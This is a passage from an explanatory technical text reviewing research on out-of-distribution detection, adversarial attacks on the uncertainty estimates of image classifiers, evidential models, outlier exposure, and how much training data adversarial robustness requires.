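Li and colleagues think that better scores won't solve the problem. A detector should determine whether an image comes from a different source than the training images, but softmax scores indicate whether the network gives several classes similar probabilities, and feature distances indicate whether the image's features are unusual. An unfamiliar image can have typical features and still be classified confidently, as the dogs that looked like cats were.

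The mismatch produces errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, and networks tend to be uncertain about them even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from photographs of unlisted classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as certain about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, and using uncertainty to detect the textures was close to guessing.

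A broader test covered 14 models trained on ImageNet, including residual networks, vision transformers and a recent convolutional design, ConvNeXt V2. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, scores based on the network's outputs accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Combining output scores with feature distances helped for some models and datasets but not others.

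Li and colleagues measured how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell them apart. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. Even this classifier made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call those errors irreducible. That word is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find more information in the features.

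A second source of error in the Mahalanobis distance is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar image and add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for detecting unlisted objects made it harder to detect textures and wildlife photographs, so no single selection worked for everything.

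### Does more data make Bayesian detection worse?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies unfamiliar images. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about its weights, would vanish, but unfamiliar images would still exist. In an experiment with three classes and a Bayesian last layer, detection of unfamiliar images did get worse as the training set grew.

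This argument applies only to weights that the training data constrain. The weight on the always-black pixel keeps its prior distribution after any number of training images, so a Bayesian network stays uncertain about that pixel. The argument does apply to Li and colleagues' experiment, because the experiment treats only the last layer as uncertain and takes the features as given. Fellaji and Pennerath varied the weights of whole networks and found that detection worked well with large networks and large training sets.

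A version of the argument still holds for false friends and for dogs that resemble cats. These images activate the same well-trained weights as familiar ones, and adding training images from the original source increases the network's confidence in its answer. The network was trained without examples of the other class, and uncertainty about its weights doesn't measure that gap.

### Models of the images themselves

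Another option is to ignore the classifier and model how likely each image is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues use a simple example to show why even a perfect model may not be the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers with an average of 0, unfamiliar ones have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although an unfamiliar number is far more likely to be near 2. Using this model to detect unfamiliar numbers gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar gives 0.92, even though that corresponds to a badly wrong model of the familiar data.

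The simple rule works only because the unfamiliar numbers are larger. If their average were −2, the rule's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model would still score 0.86. The best score therefore depends on the unfamiliar inputs, the same difficulty that Li and colleagues found with features. The example doesn't show that density is a bad choice for someone who knows nothing about those inputs in advance.

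Their tests on images were also discouraging. A density model became better at detecting unfamiliar photographs when they deliberately made it fit ImageNet features less well. A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly as a detector when they used its training loss as the score.

### Answers outside the list of classes

A classifier could also be given an extra class for inputs that fit none of its other classes, but such a class catches little beyond inputs that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues tested one on a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

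The random-set neural network in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) assigns a degree of belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. For a training image of a 3, the target belief is 1 for {3} and {3, 7}, and 0 for {1, 2}. If the network later believes strongly in {3, 7} but not in either digit alone, it has narrowed the answer to two digits without choosing between them. The range of class probabilities consistent with these beliefs serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

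Using every possible set of classes would be impractical, since ten digits give 1,024 sets, so the method keeps the single classes and adds a limited number of sets whose members have overlapping features. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, uncertainty stayed low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and was high beyond that. The thesis reports that the method detected unfamiliar inputs better than Bayesian and ensemble methods on several datasets, including tests of telling MNIST digits from Japanese characters and clothing.

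These comparisons come from the method's own developer. Manchingal leaves out the empty set because no training image has that label, so the network still cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of its classes. For a shoe, its most cautious output is that the image could be any of the ten digits.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues compared models of many sizes, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on photographs from across the internet. Even the classifier trained with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on unlisted classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's. The best practical score did even worse, and much of the remaining gap closed when they used the unfamiliar photographs themselves to select the relevant features.

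## Does measured uncertainty survive a deliberate attack?

Ensembles, dropout and feature distances can flag many unfamiliar images that come from ordinary use, but an attacker may choose an image that they miss. Some researchers find that adversarial images raise a network's uncertainty and propose using the rise as an alarm, while others find that these images lower the uncertainty.

### Two sets of results that seem to conflict

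Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, report that measured uncertainty rose steeply under attack. They trained a network on a simulated dataset of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, left dropout on after training, and measured how much the output varied over 100 passes. For one picture of a grenade, the variance was 0.222. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.05 raised it to 0.555, and a stronger attack with a budget of 0.03 raised it to 5.614. The network misclassified the grenade under both attacks, so a user who rejected high-variance predictions could have caught the errors.

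These figures come from a single image, and Lekhak and colleagues warn that other attacks might not produce the same trend.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) also uses uncertainty to help detect attacks. It makes slightly changed copies of an image, measures how unstable a classifier's answers are in five ways, and passes those measures to a second network. That network decides whether the image is unaltered or shows one of five kinds of attack, and it was right 90.7% of the time. However, the system learned from examples of the same five kinds of attack, so its success is weak evidence about how an ordinary classifier's uncertainty behaves.

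By contrast, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with one caption per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". Attacks with a budget of only 1/255 cut its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 64% to below 6%. All three attacks they tried also lowered the entropy of its predictions on most of the datasets, meaning that the predictions became more confident.

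An attack designed only to change the label might leave the uncertainty score high, while one that also targets the score would lower it. But this difference doesn't explain why Lekhak and colleagues and Lu and colleagues got opposite results, because both used attacks that targeted only the label.

### Past the boundary

A better explanation is how far the attack pushes the image after the answer changes. Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads by 3 points, so its probability is 0.95 and the prediction's entropy is 0.28 bits. As an attack reduces the lead to zero, entropy rises to 1 bit. If the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 3 points, entropy falls back to 0.28 bits, and at 7 points it is 0.01. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary therefore leaves entropy high, while one that pushes the wrong class's lead beyond the right class's original lead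 gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one had.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, observed both stages in networks trained on CIFAR-10. When an attack was designed to cause a wrong answer, uncertainty first rose and then fell as the attack's budget grew. *USAD* (2026) supports the first stage with a simple classifier of two-dimensional points. The output's measured sensitivity to small changes rose substantially as points moved closer to the decision boundary.

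Whether an attack raises or lowers entropy also depends on how high entropy was beforehand. If the right class leads by only 1 point, entropy is already 0.84 bits, and altering the image until the wrong class leads by 3 points lowers it. CLIP gets about a third of the unaltered images wrong, so its entropy is probably already high for many of them. This could explain why attacks usually lower CLIP's entropy, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

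The grenade fits this account less well, because the stronger attack raised the variance most. A variance of 5.614 probably describes raw class scores, since a probability lies between 0 and 1 and its variance can't exceed 0.25. This may explain the increase. In this network, dropout acts just before the last layer. If an attack doubled all the features entering that layer, it would roughly double the gaps between scores and quadruple their variance. It would also raise softmax confidence. A larger variance of this kind can therefore accompany a more confident wrong answer.

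Attackers can also target the label and the uncertainty score together. Ledda and colleagues describe a 2017 detector based on dropout that caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images while rejecting only 1% of ordinary ones. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time, but they had to change the images much more. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues designed an attack to produce wrong answers with more than 95% confidence and no more measured uncertainty than the original image.

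### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker can make a classifier's confidence scores misleading without changing its answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet photographs so that networks kept the same predicted labels but became less confident in the right ones and more confident in the wrong ones.

With an attack budget of 0.005, the most confident 20% of one network's predictions were almost all wrong. This result comes from the caption to the plotted data. The paper's introduction gives a much weaker result, that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong.

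The network's unchanged accuracy of 77.67% is consistent with this. The test set has 50,000 photographs, so the network gets about 11,165 of them wrong both before and after the attack. The most confident 20% is 10,000 photographs. By moving most of the wrong answers to the top of the confidence ranking, the attack can fill nearly all of those places with errors without changing any answer. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal the attack, even though most of the answers the network is most confident in are now wrong.

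To measure the damage across all thresholds, Galil and El-Yaniv varied the share of predictions accepted and averaged the error rate among those accepted. The table gives this average, in percent, for attacks designed without access to the target network's internals. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are standard image classifiers.

| Target and uncertainty measure | No attack | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
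|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| Five ResNet-50s, attack designed on similar networks | 6.4 | 27.9 | 38.1 |
| Five ResNet-50s, attack designed on different networks | 6.4 | 18.2 | 29.1 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9.5 | 21.3 | 27.5 |

Ensembles and dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. A budget of 0.005 is little more than 1/255. Such small changes are enough because the attack only has to change the order of the confidence scores, which doesn't require pushing an image across a decision boundary.

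A network with a separate output for deciding which answers to accept did no better. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among its accepted answers rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax score instead. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested a network trained to resist ordinary adversarial attacks and found that this training gave no significant protection.

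The attack has a practical limitation, because the attacker needs to know which answers are right. A second accurate classifier could supply a good guess, and some attackers may not need to know at all. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans could raise the confidence of every approval.

Ledda and colleagues studied attacks with a simpler aim, to lower uncertainty whether or not the answer is right. Their attacks did this on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. They describe ensembles as the least robust method they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found that larger ensembles resisted attack better. Both findings can be true because Ledda and colleagues compared an ensemble of five mainly with dropout, while Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network and with each other. Ledda and colleagues also suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust.

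Raising uncertainty can also do harm. If a medical system marks every scan as doubtful, doctors have to check them all and the warning becomes useless. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested this kind of attack on a Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST digits. The network should be certain about digits and uncertain about letters. The attack could change each image by an L2 norm of up to 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly. This raised the entropy of the network's predictions on digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for detecting letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so this difference may not hold for larger networks.

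Models that answer in text have the same weakness. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks that change a model's confidence without changing the text of its answer. None of the confidence measures tested remained both informative and robust. The paper does not cover attacks on methods that generate several answers and compare their meanings.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

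Attacks can also stop uncertainty measures from flagging the images they are meant to catch. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tested networks trained on MNIST with letters in various typefaces, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographed house numbers. The networks rejected any image on which their confidence was below 0.9. The researchers then altered the images to raise the networks' confidence, limiting the change to 0.1 for the letters and 0.016 (about 4/255) for the house numbers.

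The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method rejected before and after the attack. DUQ measures the distance from an image's features to the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP apply a Gaussian process to the features.

| Method | Letters, before | Letters, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | about 40 |
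| Ensemble trained on altered images | 65 | 52 | 98 | 90 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

Every method rejected fewer images after the attack, but no method was consistently the most fragile. DUE failed almost completely on letters but still worked fairly well on house numbers. The ensembles may look stronger than they are, because Zeng and colleagues used a one-step attack on them and a ten-step attack on the other methods.

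Larger budgets usually made the attack more effective. At a budget of 0.063, DUQ rejected only 4% of the house numbers. But the ordinary ensemble rejected 76% of them at that budget, more than it had without an attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on the dataset. A single large step may also have overshot the region where the ensemble was confident.

Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs with 900 from the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100, and altered the unfamiliar ones to lower the networks' uncertainty. When the alterations were allowed to be large enough, some networks completely reversed the intended order and rejected the familiar photographs before the unfamiliar ones.

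The altered letters still look like letters to a person, and the networks have learned nothing more about letters. Their epistemic uncertainty is therefore as large as before, even though the measured value has changed. Any score that a network calculates from pixels can be vulnerable to this kind of attack, because many small pixel changes can add up in that score as they do in the class scores.

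### Networks that output evidence

Some proposed defences use evidential models, which output an amount of evidence for each class instead of only a probability. If $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$, which can't be negative, then

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $S$ increases with the total evidence. If a digit classifier has no evidence, $S$ is 10 and every digit has a probability of 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for "7" and none for the other digits, $S$ is 100 and the probability of "7" is 0.91. If the 90 units are split evenly between "1" and "7", each has a probability of 0.46.

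Nine units of evidence for every digit would also give each a probability of 0.1, but $S$ would be 100 instead of 10. In an evidential model, an $S$ of 10 means ignorance, while an $S$ of 100 with even probabilities means strong evidence that all ten digits are equally likely. The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, much as in the Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales.

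The amount of "evidence" is another output that the network learns to produce, not a count of training examples. It can therefore be high for an unfamiliar image, and an attacker can try to change it. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, acknowledge theoretical work suggesting that such amounts may not faithfully measure ignorance, but note that they often rank images usefully.

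### Retraining CLIP

Lu and colleagues turn CLIP into an evidential model without adding any new outputs. CLIP already computes a similarity between −1 and 1 for each image and caption, and they convert it to evidence with

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{similarity}_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

A similarity of 0.25 gives an $\alpha_k$ of about 57 million, which is not meaningful as a count of observations. Lu and colleagues rescale the values before reporting epistemic uncertainty, since their tests depend only on the ordering of images.

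They then continue CLIP's training on adversarial images. The objective rewards the right label and penalises any difference between the evidence for an altered image and the evidence for its original. The penalty covers both the total amount of evidence and how it is divided among the classes.

The table shows how much each part contributes to accuracy, in percent, averaged over 16 datasets. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks on labels, run here with a budget of 1/255.

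| Model | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained on altered images with correct labels | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Same, plus matching of probabilities | 45.0 | 29.1 |
| Same, plus matching of evidence | 54.2 | 30.6 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from training on altered images. Matching the evidence mainly recovers accuracy on ordinary images, though the final model is still about 10 points less accurate on them than the original. Lu and colleagues measure the difference in evidence with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Reversing that order lowers accuracy on ordinary images to 36.7%.

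Training also improved the model's uncertainty estimates, as attacked images more consistently received higher entropy than unaltered ones. The retrained model is less certain about ordinary images than the original CLIP, which is reasonable because it gets more of them wrong.

The method did badly on images far from CLIP's original training data. On satellite photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 42.7% to 19.3%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the model trained only with correct labels. Lu and colleagues argue that CLIP handled these images poorly to begin with, so matching its original evidence preserved little of value.

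### Does better robustness bring better warnings?

Training can make a network harder to fool without making it better at flagging its remaining errors. To separate these two effects, Sournac and colleagues compared their method, evidential adversarial training, with six existing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Their method trains the network to produce evidence for the right label on ordinary images and to keep that evidence stable when an attack alters the images.

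Their main score starts from the share of all images that a system both accepts and gets wrong. It averages this share over every possible acceptance rate, so lower is better. The score mixes accuracy with the quality of the warnings, but it's easy to calculate how low it could go for a given accuracy. Suppose a network gets a fraction $r$ of the images wrong and ranks every wrong answer as less certain than every right one. Accepted errors then appear only once the acceptance rate passes $1-r$, and they grow steadily to $r$. The average is the area of a triangle:

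$$\frac{1}{2}\,r^2$$

A random ranking would give $r/2$. The table compares the scores reported under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 with the best possible scores, both in percent. TRADES and IKL-AT are two later forms of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Score | Best possible score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
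| TRADES | 52.9 | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| Evidential | 55.4 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

TRADES and IKL-AT are more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, but their uncertainty scores rank errors less well. Evidential training is also more accurate under attack than the standard method, and its scores rank errors nearly as well as the standard method's. It classifies 88.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 85% for the other three methods. This is still below the 95.3% that ordinary training reached in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

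All four scores are much closer to the best possible value than to the 22 to 24 expected from a random ranking. Uncertainty therefore remains informative in these networks when an attack targets the label. A possible explanation, based on the two-stage account, is that when a network is trained to resist attacks, the attack's budget is enough to push an image across the decision boundary but not far beyond it.

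However, many errors still get through at a strict standard of safety. In another set of tests, with different changes to the training images, Sournac and colleagues measured what share of its answers a network could accept under attack while keeping the error rate at 5%. For three of the existing methods, the share was only 18% to 26%.

Sournac and colleagues also prove that the probabilities change little if an attack changes the evidence only slightly. If the attack changes the logarithm of each $\alpha_k$ by at most $\rho$, each class probability changes by a factor between $e^{-2\rho}$ and $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.70 can't fall below about 0.57. The proof doesn't establish that a trained network stays within any particular $\rho$. Training only encourages this, using altered images found during training.

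During training, the method looks for changes that disturb the evidence itself, which might protect it from attacks on that evidence. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, looking for changes that cause a wrong label gave slightly better warnings, with an average score of 6.38 instead of 6.67. That comparison used AutoAttack, which targets labels, so it can't show which version would better withstand an attack on the evidence. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work. This method therefore needs to be tested against an attacker who knows that the network rejects images with weak evidence.

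## How far can more training data close the gaps?

If 20 background pixels in a digit image can each be black or grey, the image has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and the whole MNIST training set has about 63 billion. If 300 pixels can vary this way, the number of versions of a single image has 91 digits, so collecting more data could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

A classifier doesn't have to learn each version separately, though. If its class scores are weighted sums of the pixels, the million versions affect each score through only 20 weights. Training on twenty extra images, each with a different one of the 20 pixels turned grey, could adjust all of those weights. A classifier that learned from them to ignore each speck would also ignore every combination of specks. A convolutional layer may need even fewer extra images because it shares its weights across positions.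 Weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero during training, needs no extra images.

### Assumptions in place of examples

Each of these shortcuts replaces data with an assumption, such as that the effects of pixels add up. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, tested a stronger assumption, that faint marks don't matter. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed calculations for each pixel brightness $x$:

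$$\max(0,\; x - \epsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; x - (1-\epsilon))$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, both results are 0 for any pixel no brighter than 0.1. If the grey in the 20-pixel example is that dark, the rest of the network receives the same input for all million versions, so training on the original image covers them all. Changes to the stroke still alter that input. For example, a white pixel gives 0.9 and 0.1, while one dimmed to 0.9 gives 0.8 and 0.

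This layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness to attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, it made even an ordinarily trained network nearly as robust as the best networks of the time. The layer didn't expand what the network could represent, since the original network could have learned the same calculations from data. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white, the layer made no significant difference.

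The assumption is also wrong for some images of digits. A very faint pencil stroke would vanish along with the specks.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of how a poor match between data and method can waste information. They trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using either ordinary photographs of stained tissue or infrared images of the same tissue, which record its chemistry in ten channels. Networks trained on the infrared images classified 76.4% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for those trained on the stained images. When the researchers converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones, networks trained on those reached 83.2%, so the infrared images contained the necessary information.

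The infrared networks had barely used the shapes in the tissue. Averaging each image into a single colour spectrum, which removes all shape, lowered their accuracy by less than half a point but lowered that of the stained-image networks by more than 20 points. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of deep networks to settle on simple patterns, which suits ordinary photographs better than infrared images.

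### A few images of the right kind

A few real examples can be more useful than many artificial ones. In *Fonts-2-Handwriting*, Prabhu, Han and colleagues (2019) tried to train digit classifiers for Kannada, Tamil, Gujarati, Malayalam and Devanagari without collecting any handwriting. They warped digits from a computer font to imitate the wobble of handwriting, then trained a second network to generate more images in the same style, for a total of 140,000 per script.

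Classifiers trained on these images got 60% to 75% of real handwritten digits right, depending on the script. Adding just 280 real images to the training set raised accuracy substantially for all five scripts. Accuracy rose most for the Gujarati 6, from 0.7% to 95%. People write that digit quite differently from how it looks in the font, so warping the font's version almost never produced the handwritten shape.

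If the 280 images were spread evenly over the digits, about 28 sixes accounted for the improvement. Another 140,000 warped font digits would probably have done little, because they would have repeated the wrong shape. In Young's terms, only data from another source can reduce this uncertainty. However, the test was fairly easy in one respect, because a single person wrote all the Kannada digits, and the same may be true of the other scripts. The classifiers therefore probably also learned that person's handwriting from the real training images.

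### Sixty thousand images from one scanner

The Kannada-MNIST training set has 60,000 handwritten digits, but Prabhu found that the accuracy of a network trained on it depended heavily on where the test images came from. When he divided the images at random, so that the same people's digits could appear in both training and test sets, accuracy was above 99%. It was about 97% on the main test set, which contains only digits by people who did not contribute to the training set. On Dig-MNIST, a set of 10,240 Kannada digits collected in California, accuracy was 76%.

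Eight volunteers wrote the Dig-MNIST digits, and many of them had never seen the script before. Their clumsy copies of unfamiliar shapes probably explain part of the drop, but the smaller paper and different scanner that Prabhu used seem to have mattered too. The network recognised only 61% of the zeros, and a Kannada zero has the same shape as a Western one, so inexperience with the script is unlikely to explain those errors.

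The single-author Kannada digits from the font experiment support this. Prabhu and his colleagues had used the same brand of paper and model of scanner for them. The Kannada-MNIST network got 84% of these digits right overall, but again only about 60% of the zeros. Prabhu found most of the misread digits clear to the eye, but many had stray pixels or small breaks in their strokes. He compared the stray pixels to naturally occurring adversarial perturbations and suggested they might explain the errors.

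The number of images in a training set is a misleading measure of its coverage. Forty-seven people wrote the 60,000 training digits on one size of paper, and one scanner captured them all. Another 60,000 from the same people and equipment would add few new kinds of stray mark, while a few hundred from a second scanner might add many.

### Training on noise

Collecting examples of every unfamiliar input is impossible, but a classifier only needs to learn to have low confidence on meaningless images. Hein and colleagues tried to teach this by penalising confidence on images of noise, which made up half the images in each training step. The other half were ordinary labelled photographs. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result.

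A second version, also used for the MNIST network tested on letters and clothing, penalised the network's highest confidence on any image within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image. This is similar to training on altered backgrounds, except that the aim is low confidence instead of a correct label.

The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

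| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Training on noise reduced confidence on new noise to the minimum, but a search could still find nearby images that the network classified with an average confidence of 0.985. Random samples had left most of the surrounding space uncovered, as the counting argument would suggest. Training on the worst cases found by a search closed most of this gap, even when the network was tested with a search that took five times as many steps. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall.

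MNIST was easier. Training on plain noise was enough to keep the average confidence on worst-case noise at 0.102.

Worst-case training also helped with the brightened noise that Hein and colleagues had used to test their theorem on distant inputs. When they clipped that noise to valid brightness values, the training reduced the share of images classified with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2% for the house-number network.

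Neither kind of training changed confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other classes of object but otherwise look much like those in CIFAR-10. Confidence on house numbers fell sharply, although the networks had never trained on them. Training on noise can apparently lower a network's confidence on images that lack the structure of its training photographs, but noise contains no information about how the CIFAR-10 classes differ from other classes of object.

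### Training on real images of other things

Real photographs are a natural source of that information. In *outlier exposure*, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, training uses a large collection of unrelated images alongside the labelled ones:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on labelled images} + \lambda \times \text{penalty on outliers}$$

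The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier, the penalty pushes the softmax probabilities on outliers towards being equal, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains. A common penalty is the average of $-\ln p_k$ over the classes. With ten classes, this average is 2.3 when all the probabilities are equal and 6.1 when one class has 0.99 and the others share the rest equally.

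Outlier exposure differs from training on plain noise only in the choice of images. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it doesn't require a guess about which unfamiliar images will turn up. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the guess can be quite rough. Outlier exposure significantly improved detection in both small and large image tasks, even for kinds of unfamiliar input missing from the outlier collection. The miscellaneous photographs that Rashid and colleagues used to train their extra class seem to have helped in the same way.

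The guess matters more when the unfamiliar images differ only slightly from the familiar ones. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images were not very informative on a dataset of manufactured products, where the task is to find defects. A product with a small defect looks far more like an intact one than like a landscape, so learning to reject landscapes does little to help a model detect defects. The method also has trouble when the normal images are very diverse.

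Training a digit classifier to give low confidence on characters from other scripts should help with strange shapes, but not with characters that look like digits. Lowering the classifier's confidence on those characters would also lower it on the digits they resemble.

### Why robustness can need more data than accuracy

Adversarial errors are a different case because the attacked images remain close to familiar ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved that even in a very simple problem, a classifier can need far more training examples to resist attacks than to achieve ordinary accuracy.

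In their problem, each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The average input is $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other, and a typical entry of $\theta$ is about 1 in size. Random noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$ hides this difference in any single entry, but combining all the entries reveals it. If the noise isn't too strong, one labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% error. The learner can use that example as the classifier's weights, reversing the signs if it belongs to the second class.

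If an attacker can change every number by up to $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed, $n$, satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for some constants $c$ and $c'$, provided that $\epsilon$ is neither tiny nor too large. Apart from the logarithm, the requirement grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The lower limit applies to every possible learning method, so no cleverer algorithm could avoid it.

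A worked example shows where the extra demand comes from. Let there be 10,000 numbers, with every entry of $\theta$ equal to 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. With one example as the weights, the weighted sum for a new input averages 10,000 in favour of the right class and varies by about 2,600, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But each weight is mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can use all of it, shifting the sum by

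$$0.25 \times 4.1 \times 10{,}000 \approx 10{,}200$$

The attack cancels the average lead of 10,000, and accuracy falls to about 47%. Averaging ten examples does not change the lead but reduces the noise in the weights, so the same attack shifts the sum by only about 3,800. The classifier is then almost always right, even under attack.

More examples from the same source remove the weakness in this problem, so the uncertainty is epistemic even in the narrow sense. More data didn't help in the earlier two-number example, based on the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, because the most accurate classifier was fragile. The results differ because an attacker can exploit either noise in what a classifier has learned or real patterns that a small change can reverse, and more data averages out only the noise.

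Experiments suggest that a shortage of data matters for real images too. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images until it correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one. The same approach on MNIST gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. On photographed house numbers, a dataset with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did as more training images were used.

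This differs from the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, in which extra images barely reduced the success of ordinary attacks. They used ordinary training, whereas Schmidt and colleagues also trained on attacked versions of the images. Extra data seems to help much more when models are trained for robustness.

### Half a billion training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have used image generators to make more. The best accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255 has risen slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that it went from 44% to 71% in six years. They also found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

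Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% by training a large network on 500 million images, nearly all of them generated. To predict what further growth would bring, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss under attack with a formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

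Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. Its value depended on the quality of the generated images. It was 0.56 for one of the best generators and an estimated 0.48 for a perfect one.

Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors of the time. The network would also have to grow along with the data, because otherwise the formula's first term stops shrinking. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar need for larger networks among those whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs. Adding generated images helped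 at first, but the gains eventually faded if the network stayed the same size, perhaps partly because generated images are lower quality.

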